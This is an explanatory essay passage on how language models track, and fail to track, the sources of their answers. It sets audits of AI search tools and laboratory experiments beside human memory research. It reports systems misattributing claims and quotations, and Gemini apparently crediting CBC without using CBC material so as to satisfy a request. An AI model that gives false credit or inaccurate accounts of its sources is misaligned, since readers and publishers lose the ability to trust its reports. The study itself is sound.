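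Llama's matching of names is much like the shortcut a person takes when they assume that a restaurant tip came from a magazine. Both choose a source by how well its subject fits. This often works, since a document that names Uganda is more likely than most to have supplied a fact about Uganda, but it fails when the fact came from another source.

Llama's citations resemble human source judgements only in their pattern of successes and failures. A person judges where a memory came from after the original event is over, whereas the model still has the document in its context and can compare names there without using any trace of how it produced the answer. Human source judgements also draw on remembered sights, sounds and thoughts, and nobody has found a counterpart to these in Llama's citations.

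Llama may not have been judging where its answer came from. It was instructed to use and cite a document with relevant information, and citing every relevant document would satisfy much of that instruction. People can also slow down and check their first impression. The experiment couldn't show whether Llama can do this too, because it gave the model a half-finished sentence and no room to reason.

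### Errors in AI search engines and news assistants

Audits of commercial products show how often readers encounter bad citations. They reveal less about the causes, because the auditors judge the finished answer and can only guess which pages the system processed.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025) reports a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The researchers ran each query only once.

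*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is closer to everyday use. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Of the 2,709 answers they evaluated, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers overall. The rate was 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity, 24% for ChatGPT and 72% for Gemini.

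The answers date from May and June 2025, and the products have changed since. The share of BBC answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% to 37% over the previous six months. The 31% also includes answers that gave no source, so it is not a rate of misattribution. We have to sort the individual errors to see what the source-tracking account can explain.

**The system retrieved the wrong document.** Copilot's answer to a BBC question was that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and it cited a BBC article from 2006. The citation identified the article correctly. The answer failed to account for the article's date, but the main fault was choosing that article for a question about the present.

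Most of the errors the Tow Center found probably belong in this group too. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of 200 excerpts, but the user supplied those excerpts, and a tool that never found the original article had no record of its publisher. Such a tool should have said it couldn't find the article, but the tools rarely did. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. This looks more like the guessing that produces invented references than like confusion between sources.

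Some tools cited republished copies of articles instead of the originals, as Perplexity Pro did for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles. The *Tribune* lost the credit and the visitors, but the citations were both correct and faithful if the tool had used the copies to write its answers.

When Radio France asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity presented as fact a satirical column's claim that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility. This is a real counterpart to the novel in which a herb cures malaria, because the system treated satire as factual reporting. If labelling the column as satire made Perplexity drop the claim, that would fit the source attribution account, but the audit didn't test this.

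**The system misread the document.** Gemini told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that Donald Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited said the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. ChatGPT told the BBC that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but the cited article said the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. Both answers cited the right page but misreported its content, so better source attribution wouldn't have prevented the errors.

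Gemini credited the right content to the wrong source when the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked it how the Los Angeles fires started. It wrote that CBC News reports had highlighted the role of climate change, but the link beside the claim led to NPR, an American broadcaster, and none of the answer's five sources was from CBC. Evaluators found false or unverifiable claims of this sort in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's.

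This is plainly a source-tracking failure, since the system ignored source information that it had printed in the same sentence. But it may not involve any confusion about the source. The question had asked for CBC sources, and EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming CBC without using its material. If so, the instruction meant to improve the sourcing caused the false credit.

A misattributed quotation is harder to explain in that way. ChatGPT told LRT that Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister, had said this, and the cited article attributed the words to her. Nothing in the question favoured Zelensky, but he is much more famous, and the error resembles those in which a model credits a paper to a better-known author. It still isn't certain that the model had retained the quotation without its speaker,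 because it may have misread the name when it processed the article.

Some errors fit more than one group. In May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot who the pope was. Copilot replied that it was Francis, added that he had died on 21 April, and cited the same Wikipedia page for both statements. This may be post-rationalization of an outdated answer, with "Francis" coming from the weights and the citation added afterwards. Copilot may also have used the page but failed to conclude from it that Francis was no longer pope. Only an experiment on the system itself, such as changing the page and asking again, could distinguish the two explanations.

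In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) looked mainly at missing credit, which is a different problem from wrong credit. They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 recent Canadian news articles with web search turned on. When the question named only a topic, the share of answers that linked to a Canadian news site ranged from 29% for ChatGPT to 69% for Gemini, but the share that named the outlet in the text ranged from 1% to 16%.

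When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the share of answers naming the outlet rose, ranging from 74% for Grok to 97% for Claude. Bridgman and Owen take this as evidence that leaving out the name is a design choice rather than a limit on the models' abilities. But the name was already in the question, so a model could repeat it without having tracked where its information came from, much as Gemini did with CBC.

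## Confusing one's own words with someone else's

When Gemini credited CBC with a claim from NPR, it confused two outside sources. A model can also confuse its own words with a user's, as in the tax example, where it treats its own guess that the user is self-employed as something the user said. Avoiding this error takes reality monitoring, the ability to distinguish what one generated oneself from what came from outside. Psychologists have tested this ability in people for decades, and in 2026 researchers gave similar tests to language models.

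### How people mix up their own ideas and other people's

One standard test uses pairs of words. Garrison and colleagues gave 45 people 192 familiar pairs, such as "Laurel and Hardy". People read or heard both words of some pairs, but for others they got only the first word and had to think of the second. Later they were given only the first words, mixed with new ones, and said whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it, or never met the pair.

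People recognised 90% of the pairs they had completed themselves and 83% of the others, which fits the well-known finding that people remember things better when they produce them. Errors on the completed pairs were also more likely to be source errors, in which people said they had perceived a word they had imagined. Garrison and colleagues interpret this as an externalization bias. The measure may exaggerate the bias, because people forgot fewer of the completed pairs, and that alone makes source errors a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

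People can remember an item better without knowing its source better. In *Misattributing the Source of Self-Generated Representations Related to Dissociative and Psychotic Symptoms*, people recognised 88% of the items they had generated and only 65% of those the experimenter had supplied, but they identified the source with almost the same accuracy, 82% for their own items and 84% for the experimenter's.

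Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the standard test for inadvertent plagiarism in 1989. Groups of four students took turns naming members of a category, such as birds. Each student then tried to recall their own examples, and finally tried to think of ones nobody had mentioned. The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes a summary of the results by the psychologist Ronald Kellogg. When recalling their own examples, 75% of the students included at least one that wasn't theirs, and 70% gave at least one old example as new. But only about 3% to 9% of responses were plagiarised.

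People can also mistake a computer's answers for their own. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a computer to find words in puzzles, and they plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had.

Brown and Murphy's test can detect when people claim a partner's ideas as their own, but not when they credit their own ideas to a partner, because participants never have to recall a partner's examples. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) added that task in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*. They also let people stop when they ran out of memories. Brown and Murphy had required a fixed number of answers, which may have led some students to guess.

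Pairs of people named members of eight categories and came back a day and a week later. Those who tried to recall their partner's examples made about twice as many source errors as those who tried to recall their own. This happened because people remember their own ideas better, so more of those ideas come to mind whichever list they are trying to write, and not because they were being generous with credit. In a follow-up experiment, people sorted everything they remembered into two columns, "Own answers" and "Partner's answers". After a week, they put 17% of their own remembered ideas and 22% of their partner's in the wrong column, a difference that wasn't statistically reliable. The apparent direction of a bias can therefore depend on how researchers count the errors.

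People are more likely to mistake someone else's idea for their own after they have improved it. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012), groups of four invented unusual uses for objects such as a brick. They then thought of ways to improve some of the ideas and pictured others in use. A week later, they tried to recall only their own ideas. On average, they wrongly claimed about 1.4 of the 12 ideas from other people that they had improved for their own use, 0.5 of the 12 they had pictured, and 0.3 of the 12 they had done nothing with. Improving an idea for an elderly person led to as much plagiarism as improving it for oneself, so personal relevance doesn't explain the effect. Perfect and Stark think that improving an idea leaves the same traces of thinking as inventing one, and that people use those traces to judge which ideas are theirs.

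Even unrelated effort can lead people to mistake someone else's solution for their own. In *The Eureka Error*, Preston and Wegner had pairs of people take turns solving anagrams while squeezing a handgrip. People claimed their partner's solutions more often if they had squeezed hard during the problem and relaxed as the solution appeared. They seem to have taken the effort of squeezing as a sign that they had solved the anagram themselves.

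### The word-pair test on six models

Ranjan and colleagues adapted the word-pair test for six open models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and two from Meta's Llama family. In each trial, the model either repeated a second word the researchers had supplied or produced one itself. It then had to label the word "external" or "internal".

The models' perfect scores on their own words in the immediate test are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem. The models still had the word in their context, and they leaned towards answering "internal" in most conditions. A model that always answered "internal" would also have scored 100% on its own words.

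Accuracy on supplied words ranged from 48% to 100%. Many of the errors began when the model miscopied the word it was given, an encoding failure that Ranjan and colleagues call a *reading hallucination*. The smallest Gemma model miscopied 63% of the supplied words when it had to do the whole task in one reply.

Four of the six models had an estimated accuracy of at least 95% when they repeated the word correctly. But when the researchers divided the task into several turns, the smallest Gemma model copied 90% of the words correctly and then recognised only 54% of those as supplied, which is close to chance.

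A second experiment was more like the human one. The models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about source. Without feedback, their average accuracy was 76% for supplied words and 38% for their own. The second figure is worse than flipping a coin, which suggests that the models leaned towards one answer. The same results look different when we count the answers instead:

| | Answered "external" | Answered "internal" |
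|---|---|---|
| Supplied words | 76% | 24% |
| The model's own words | 62% | 38% |

The models answered "external" most of the time for both kinds of word. A model that couldn't distinguish the sources would give that answer equally often for both, and it would still score well on supplied words if it usually answered "external". Only the 15-point difference between the rows is evidence that the models could distinguish the sources.

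To separate this ability from the lean, psychologists calculate a measure of sensitivity called d′:

d′ = z(share of own words called "internal") − z(share of supplied words called "internal")

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. If a model calls the same share of both kinds of word "internal", d′ is zero, whatever that share is. The averages in the table give a d′ of about 0.4, but most models had a d′ near zero. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, with a d′ of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

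A model with a d′ of 2 and no bias toward either answer would be right about 84% of the time on both kinds of word, close to the human scores of 82% and 84%. By contrast, one of the larger Gemma models labeled all of its own words "external" in 376 of 400 runs. Under the multinomial model, most of these language models had almost no source discrimination, and their scores came mainly from how they guessed. Their bias resembles the human externalization bias, but people usually identify the source correctly despite it.

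Telling the models whether each answer was correct raised their average accuracy to 57% on their own words but lowered it to 57% on supplied words. The feedback helped Llama 3.3 70B in the shorter runs, where the model's d′ rose to 2.3, but the smallest Gemma model started getting the labels backwards, with a d′ of about −1. Reading hallucinations no longer explained most of the source errors. Without feedback, the models recognised 79% of the supplied words they had copied correctly and 68% of those they had not.

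The pairs came earlier in the same conversation, so the models should have had access to them. But Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum context length at their software's default. If that default was too short for the longer runs, some early pairs may have dropped out of the context before the test.

All six models are also much less capable than the best current ones, and lists of single words are an unusually hard test because one word looks much like another. A user's statement about their job, by contrast, comes in a sentence, in a turn that the chat program has marked as the user's. These results show that some models can lose track of who supplied what, but not how often a current chatbot would make the mistake in the tax example.

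### Recognising a message as one's own

The markers around each turn should make it easy to tell who said what in the tax example. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use these markers. They presented each of 150 short, neutral descriptions in a conversation as the model's own message, as the user's, and as a system instruction, changing only the markers. The models hadn't written any of the descriptions, so the experiment tests whether they follow the role assigned to a message, not whether they recognise their own writing. For an ordinary chatbot, following the assigned role matters more in practice, because its context is its record of what it said earlier.

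For each layer of a model, the researchers measured how far apart the three versions of a text were in the model's internal activity, and calculated

R = distance between user and system versions / average distance from the model's version to the other two

A small R means that the model represents the two outside versions similarly and its own differently. This was true of 13 of 25 open models. The researchers then asked each model who had written the message. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for those than for any others. Only seven models met this fairly low threshold, and all seven were among the 13. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave "you" a probability of 77% for its own messages and at most 7% for the rest.

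Li and colleagues next edited the internal difference in six of the seven models. When they gave a model's own message the internal pattern of a user's message, the rate of "you" fell to 7% or less. The reverse edit led models to label a user's message as their own, although the effect was small in some models. Random edits of the same size had much less effect.

The edits also changed what the models did next. In a number-guessing game, one player wrote a message saying they would choose the secret number. The model should have waited for a guess if it had written the message, and guessed if the user had written it. The edits pushed the models that could play the game properly towards the wrong role, although nobody had asked them who wrote the message. This is good evidence for the fourth premise of the source-tracking account, because the researchers changed only the model's internal signal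 of the source, and the models then made a mistake about something else. But the researchers created the confusion themselves, so the game doesn't show that it happens on its own.

Recognition could also depend on a superficial cue. In the standard chat format for Qwen3.8-27B, the model's own messages include an empty space for reasoning, which other messages lack. When the researchers removed this space and had the model answer without reasoning, it answered "you" for only 10% of its own messages, down from 79%. With reasoning turned on, it still did so for 63%. The model seems to have inferred the source partly from the message's layout, much as people infer the source of a memory from its features.

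The markers that show who wrote each turn of a conversation can also be wrong, because a developer can write words into a model's turn. In Anthropic's introspection experiment, researchers put an out-of-place word in Claude's reply. A model that relied only on the markers would have claimed the word as its own, but Claude usually disowned it. Claude could have done this just by noticing that the word didn't fit. However, it accepted the word more often when researchers had activated the matching concept beforehand. The text was the same in both cases, so Claude's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal activity.

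This closely parallels the handgrip experiment. In both, researchers planted false evidence of earlier mental work, and the person or model became more likely to claim something they hadn't produced. The result suggests that Claude can use something like the traces of thinking that help people identify their own ideas. But an out-of-place word is an easy case, and the model would have less reason to suspect a plausible false statement in its turn.

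### Reading another model's memory

In some newer systems, one model reads another's key-value cache instead of receiving text from it. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) tested whether the receiving model can still tell its own information from the other model's.

Two copies of the same model each read a private card about choosing a delivery service. One copy, Theta, had to choose the most reliable service, and the other, Lambda, the fastest. Only Lambda's card mentioned a $6 surcharge on Thursdays. Xu then let Theta read Lambda's cache along with its own. Each attention head combined the two as follows:

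result = Theta's + β × (Lambda's − Theta's)

β = Z of Lambda / (Z of Theta + Z of Lambda)

The first line combines what the head would have read from each cache alone. Z is the total attention that a cache attracts before scaling, so β is Lambda's share of the attention. The calculation doesn't depend on which cache belongs to Theta.

Theta could now give the $6 surcharge every time, so it was getting Lambda's information. But when Xu asked which priority Theta had received at the start, Theta often named Lambda's. The table shows how often this happened in two small models. The cache results cover 600 versions of the task, and the text message results cover a separate set.

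| How Lambda's information reached Theta | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 0% |
| Cache at the same positions as Theta's own | 49% | 49% |
| Cache placed in front of Theta's own | 5% | 43% |
| Text message signed by Lambda | 0% | 0% |
| Unsigned text message | 15% | 0% |

We would expect an error rate of about half if ownership had no effect on Theta's answers. Because Xu had swapped the priorities so that each belonged to Theta as often as to Lambda, a model that favored some priorities regardless of owner would be wrong half the time. Having Lambda's name in the cache didn't help, and rewriting Lambda's card in the third person ("Participant Lambda was assigned...") made little difference.

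Moving the cache in front of Theta's own nearly eliminated the error in Qwen, but Theta didn't become better at telling the priorities apart. When Xu asked for Lambda's priority, Qwen's correct answers fell from 17% to 13% after the move, and Llama's from 41% to 32%. The move made Lambda's priority less likely to come up in answers about either priority. After the move, Llama almost always said that it was *using* its own priority but still named Lambda's as the one it had *received* in 43% of answers.

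Theta's own reports couldn't reveal the problem. In a version that gave Lambda's cache double weight, Qwen said in 96% of answers that another participant's memory had been inserted. It said the same in 94% of answers when the inserted memory was a copy of its own, so it could detect a change but not whose memory had been inserted.

The confusion could spread to other statements. In one run at double weight, Theta had chosen Plan Oak for its reliability. After the link opened, it wrote that it had chosen Plan Sage because speed mattered most to it. All four premises hold here. The content came from Lambda, Theta didn't use the name identifying the source, it treated the content as its own, and without the link it described its choice correctly. The experiment used small models, an artificial task and a link that Xu built for the purpose, so we can't infer how often this would happen in a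 working system. The result contrasts with the cache transplant by Afendulev and colleagues, in which the stored state carried information about whether an answer came from a document. A cache can apparently carry a cue to one kind of source without a usable record of who owns it.

### Old work presented as new

In the last part of Brown and Murphy's experiment, students made a different mistake by offering old examples as new ones. A language model could do the same if a user asked for an original research idea and it proposed a method from a paper in its training data. The method might work well, but the claim that it is new would be false.

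Finding an earlier paper with the same method wouldn't prove that the model had copied it. The model could have worked out the method for itself, as OLMo could have done with the line of mathematics that a search found in its training data. Researchers would need evidence that the paper was in the training data and that the model would not have proposed the method without it.

"Inadvertent" may be the wrong word for a language model's plagiarism. The review *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013) defines inadvertent plagiarism as claiming another person's idea without remembering having met it before. A model without web search nearly always fits that definition, because ordinary training gives it little record of individual documents. But for people the word implies that they could have remembered the source, as Robert Louis Stevenson eventually did. He thought the opening of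 *Treasure Island* was original until, years later, he picked up a book by Washington Irving and recognised his own characters and details in it. If a model never stored the source, it hasn't forgotten anything, and "unacknowledged copying" would describe its mistake better.

However, people can avoid repeating old ideas without knowing where they came from. Brown and Murphy's students only had to notice that someone had already mentioned an example. In the first of their two experiments, Perfect and Stark found that people presented fewer old ideas as new if they had pictured the old ideas before being asked for new ones, which probably made the old ideas easier to recognise. This skill is closer to item detection than to source discrimination, so a model could have it even if training never stored the source.

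Some evidence suggests that models have the necessary information. Yu and colleagues could often tell from a model's internal activity whether a passage was in its training data. Nobody has shown that a model can use such a signal to withhold an idea from its training data. If a model could do this but still presented such an idea as new, its mistake would be much more like a student's.

Calling copying "inadvertent" also doesn't settle whether the copier is responsible. Since a 1976 case over George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord", US courts have treated subconscious copying as infringement, just like deliberate copying. The word is hardest to defend when the earlier work is in the model's context. A model that reads a paper and then offers its method as a new idea still has the title and authors available, as Theta had Lambda's name.

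## Whether better source tracking makes answers more accurate

The fourth premise of the source-tracking account is that getting the source right would have prevented the factual error. One way to test this is to make people or models rely on sources more carefully and see whether they get more facts right. Psychologists did this with eyewitnesses in the 1980s, and AI researchers have since tried something similar through several changes to training, prompting and word choice.

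### Asking witnesses where they saw it

In 1989, Lindsay and Johnson showed people a picture of four people in a cluttered office, then had them read a description of it about 400 words long. For half of them, the description also mentioned eight items that weren't in the picture. Everyone then took a surprise memory test on 32 items. One version asked whether each item had been in the picture, and the other asked whether it had been in the picture, the text, both or neither.

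People who had read the misleading text claimed on the yes-or-no test to have seen things they had only read about, but the text had no such effect on the source test. Nuest (1993) describes this result in *And That's the Way It Was?*, a master's thesis that repeated the study with the same materials. Lindsay and Johnson worried that the instructions for the source test had warned people that some things appeared only in the text, so they ran the experiment again without that hint and got the same result. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same pattern in 128 older people.

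This is good evidence for the fourth premise because the two groups had seen the same picture and read the same text, and only the question differed. It also counts against Elizabeth Loftus's early theory that misleading information overwrites the original memory. If overwriting fully explained the errors, asking about the source would come too late to help.

However, Lindsay and Johnson found that people who took the source test also correctly credited fewer details to the picture. They attributed this to a stricter standard, which helped people reject false details but also made them assign some true ones to the text.

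The thesis gives enough data to estimate how large this cost can be. Nuest waited a week between the picture and the text, and analysed the answers of 99 students. Out of eight things in each category, the students said on average that they had seen:

| | Yes-or-no test | Source test |
|---|---|---|
| Things that were only in the picture | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Things that were only in the misleading text | 2.10 | 1.16 |

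These averages include students who had read an accurate text, for whom the things in the second row were new. If we convert the averages to shares, d′, the measure of sensitivity from the word-pair tests, is about 0.47 for both versions of the test. Among the misled students alone, it rises only from about 0.27 to 0.36 with the source question. By this rough calculation, the source question mostly made people more cautious, much as a warning did for the people who circled recombined nonsense words.

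Nuest's data do not fully support the conclusion that source monitoring prevented the effect of the misleading text. The misleading text added about 0.8 false memories on the yes-or-no test and 0.4 on the source test, but the difference between those two increases was not statistically reliable. The scoring may also have favoured the source test. According to the thesis, only the answer "picture" counted as claiming to have seen something, although participants who answered "both" were also claiming to have seen it.

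People can also reject a false detail without remembering the true one. In 1994, Payne, Toglia and Anastasi combined 44 experiments in which people chose between what they had originally seen and something new, with the misleading detail left out. Misled people still did about 4% worse on average than people who hadn't been misled. Mistaking the source of the misleading detail couldn't explain why they picked the new item, so some of the damage was to the memory itself or to their access to it.

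### Forcing a model to use its memory or its context

To run a similar comparison on a language model, researchers need to know which source the model used for each answer. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to arrange this by leaving the model only one source at a time. Their method, AttriWiki, starts with passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and works as follows:

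1. A program picks out names in a passage, such as King Henry III in a passage about the Battle of Evesham, and another model selects up to three of them.
2. The researchers test whether the model under study can produce the name without being given it, using three different prompts. If any of the three works, they count the name as known.
3. If the name is known, they remove it from the passage, so the model has to recall it from its weights.
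4. If the name is unknown, they leave it in the passage and remove a different one, so the model has to read it from the context.
5. They add an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, let the model complete it, and record the model's internal activity.

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Boer and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activity whether an answer came from memory or context. They scored them by macro-F1, which is

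F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

averaged over the two kinds of answer. Precision is the share of the probe's "memory" labels that are right, and recall is the share of real memory answers that it finds, and likewise for context. A score of 1 is perfect.

The best probe scored 0.96 on activity at the end of the name. A linear probe that combined several layers scored 0.94 to 0.96 at that point, and 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer, before the model had written the whole name.

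The names that a model knows tend to be famous, so a probe might have achieved these scores by detecting fame. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored between 0.65 and 0.68, so the wording contains some information about the source, but not enough to explain a score of 0.96. The probe might also be detecting whether the model has the fact in its weights, regardless of whether the model used it. To test this, the researchers asked questions that the model could answer from either source. The probe labelled 87% of those answers as coming from context, whereas a detector of stored knowledge would have labelled them as memory.

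That check doesn't rule out that the probe only detects whether the answer appears anywhere in the passage. To test for this, Boer and colleagues put the right answer into an unrelated passage. The linear probe's accuracy fell to 72%, and a more complex probe's fell to 54%, close to chance. So part of the signal probably depends on matching words. It's hard to say how much, because the model could have copied the answer from the unrelated passage, and nobody knows which source it used.

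### What the 70% figure means

The researchers next asked whether answers from the wrong source were more often false. In one condition, the model knew the answer but got an irrelevant passage, so it should have used its memory. In the other, it didn't know the answer but got a passage containing it, so it should have used the passage. They counted an answer as a mismatch if the probe traced it to the wrong source.

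Mismatches went with more errors in both conditions. Relying on the irrelevant passage raised the error rate by up to about 70%, and relying on memory when the passage was needed raised it by about 30%. Boer and colleagues measured the effect as relative risk:

relative risk = error rate with a mismatch / error rate without one

A 70% increase is a relative risk of 1.7. If the model made errors on 20% of the questions where it used the right source, it would make errors on 34% of the others, not 90%.

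The figure is an association, because the researchers sorted answers the model had already given and did not test whether making it switch sources changed the answer. At least two other explanations could produce the same pattern. Some facts are only weakly stored, and on those a model may be both more likely to rely on the passage and more likely to be wrong for other reasons. The order of events could also be reversed. For this analysis, the probe read the activity at the first token of the answer, so if the model had already chosen a wrong name from the passage, the probe could have picked up that choice.

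The smaller figure, a relative risk of 1.3, is also strange. A model that answers from memory without having learned the answer should be wrong nearly every time. If it were, this figure would mean that it was also wrong about 77% of the time when it used a passage containing the answer, which is hard to believe. More likely, the probe put many answers in the wrong group, which would make the effect of using the wrong source look smaller than it is. Marking errors may also have contributed, because the automatic marking sometimes rejected correct answers, such as "smaller" where the reference answer was "smaller houses".

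The cache experiments by Afendulev and colleagues come closer to showing a cause, because editing the stored state made models switch between "Tokyo" and "Paris". But such a switch makes an answer more accurate only if the model switches to the source that is right. Boer and colleagues also found that many errors remained even when the model had used the source it should have.

### Web addresses in the training text

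Other researchers have tried to improve models' knowledge by adding source information to the training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people and measured how much each model could later recall. In some of the training sets, seven-eighths of the text was junk, meaning biographies of so many other people that the model rarely saw any of them twice. With this junk included, a model that saw each useful biography 100 times stored only about a twentieth as much as it did without the junk. Putting the same special token in front of every useful biography raised this to about half of the amount stored without junk.

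The token labels where a text comes from, much as a web domain such as wikipedia.org does. The model isn't told that text with this label is worth learning, but it can discover that such text is often repeated. Adding the token made the models' recall more accurate, even though they weren't asked to name a source. This gain can be explained without source monitoring. Without the token, the models made errors because they had failed to store the facts, so the label corrected missing knowledge rather than confusion about its source.

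In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao and colleagues (2025) put the real address of each page's website before its text for the first 90% of training, then left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on a third less data matched the average test scores of an ordinary one. Both models drew on the same collection of web pages, so cleaner data can't be the reason.

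Scrambling the addresses into meaningless strings worked about as well, though. A scrambled address doesn't identify a page as coming from an encyclopedia, but it still shows which pages belong together, so the benefit seems to come from grouping documents. The tests also covered general abilities such as common-sense reasoning, as well as facts. Another result from the same study is more relevant to the source-attribution account: putting a made-up address, factquizmaster.com, before a question improved the trained model's answers on common knowledge. This suggests a model can hold the right answer and be more likely to give it when the prompt indicates what kind of text to produce. A model would need to use such cues to keep a novel's malaria cure out of medical advice.

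Later studies found limits. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi compared several kinds of label and found that web addresses sped up training, while quality scores and topic labels gave no clear benefit. Even web addresses improved test results only when the prompts were fairly long. Higuchi and colleagues (2025) offer a reason in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They trained models on artificial languages, so they knew which hidden rules had produced each text and could use those rules as labels. Models trained with the labels did better when a prompt was long enough to reveal the rules, and worse when it was too short.

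A model trained with labels apparently relies on them for some of what it would otherwise learn to infer from the text. When the label is missing and the text is short, the model does worse than if it had been trained without labels. Most factual questions are short, such as when a town was founded.

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether a model could say where a fact came from, but none of these studies did.

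### "According to Wikipedia"

A cheaper method is to name the source in the prompt. Weller and colleagues (2023), in *"According to . . ."*, added phrases such as "According to Wikipedia" to questions and measured how much of each answer appeared word for word in Wikipedia. Their measure, QUIP-Score, is

QUIP-Score = short character sequences in the answer that also occur in Wikipedia / all such sequences in the answer

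The phrase raised the score, and instructions to avoid Wikipedia or use another source lowered it. Answers to factual questions often became more accurate too, or at least no less accurate.

The apparent improvement in both attribution and accuracy could come from style alone, because the score measures wording and encyclopedic prose shares more phrases with an encyclopedia. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would still score well on the words it shares with Wikipedia's sentence about Canberra. The score also can't show that a Wikipedia article supplied the fact, for the same reason a match in OLMoTrace can't.

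The gain in accuracy could also have another explanation. Many of the standard test questions were written from Wikipedia, so asking for Wikipedia may lead the model to answer in the form that the test expects. A useful control would name an equally formal source unrelated to the question. If "according to a chemistry journal" helped just as much with questions about films, the source's style or apparent authority would explain the gain.

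### Training models to cite and quote

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) improves citations without human labels. For each statement in an answer, the method removes the cited sentences from the context and measures how much less likely the statement becomes. It then keeps only the cited sentences and measures how likely the statement remains. Adding these two comparisons gives a reward of

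reward = log p(statement | cited sentences only) − log p(statement | context without the cited sentences)

A citation scores highly when the model can produce the statement from the cited sentences alone but not from the rest of the context. Using this score to choose among several candidate citations, or training the model to prefer high-scoring ones, improved citation quality by up to 5.3 points on a standard test of long answers.

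*SelfCite* improves attribution. When it only chooses among candidate citations, the statement stays the same, so it can't become more accurate. CREDIT likewise improved models' reports of their sources without changing their answers much, and rewarding search agents for correct answers did not improve their citations. The reward in *SelfCite* also undervalues citations for facts the model could already state without the source, as do other methods that remove passages.

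Teaching a model to quote its sources comes closer to changing the answer, because the model has to find text that supports what it says. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a model trained to answer from web pages and back up each answer with an exact quotation. Human raters judged 80% of its answers to one set of factual questions both plausible and supported. When the model could decline the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, 90% of its remaining answers met that standard.

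Two things other than source tracking could account for much of this result. The model could read the answer on a web page, which would help even without quoting, so a fair test would compare it with a model that reads the same pages but doesn't quote them. And the rise from 80% to 90% came from the model declining to answer hard questions, much as the source test made witnesses more cautious.

GopherCite also made an error that better citing would not fix. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the drink's slogan. It quoted the right page exactly but treated an advertisement as a factual claim. The source-tracking account can still apply here, as it does to Perplexity's use of a satirical column, but identifying which page the words came from was not enough to prevent the error.

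In *Verifiable by Design* (2024), Zhang, Marone and colleagues did not give models web pages, but trained them to prefer those of their own answers that shared long passages with Wikipedia. The models then quoted up to 130% more and did somewhat better on a test of truthfulness. They had no page to read the answers from, so that cannot explain the improvement. But preferring Wikipedia's sentences also selects for better content, so a model could learn to say more true things without keeping any record that the sentences came from Wikipedia.

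### Making the model favour its context

The last method changes how much weight a model gives to each source as it writes. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call it context-aware decoding. At each step, the program runs the model once with the document and once without, then scores each possible next token y:

score(y) = (1 + α) · log p(y | document, question) − α · log p(y | question)

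The larger α is, the more the score favours tokens that the document made more likely. The score has the same form as the correction that recovered overshadowed facts, except that the comparison removes the whole document instead of a few distinctive words.

Suppose a document says the capital of France is Tokyo. With the document, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Tokyo" 0.4. Without it, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.01. With α = 1, "Tokyo" scores 2 × log 0.4 − log 0.01, or about 2.8, and "Paris" scores about −1.0, so the model answers "Tokyo" when it would otherwise have answered "Paris".

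On summaries, where the document is by definition the right source, the method improved a LLaMA model's factual consistency score by 14.3%. It also helped greatly on questions whose documents researchers had altered to contradict what the model had learned in training. On those tests, however, the "correct" answer is whatever the altered document says, so a higher score means that the model followed its context. The answer itself may be false, as "Tokyo" is.

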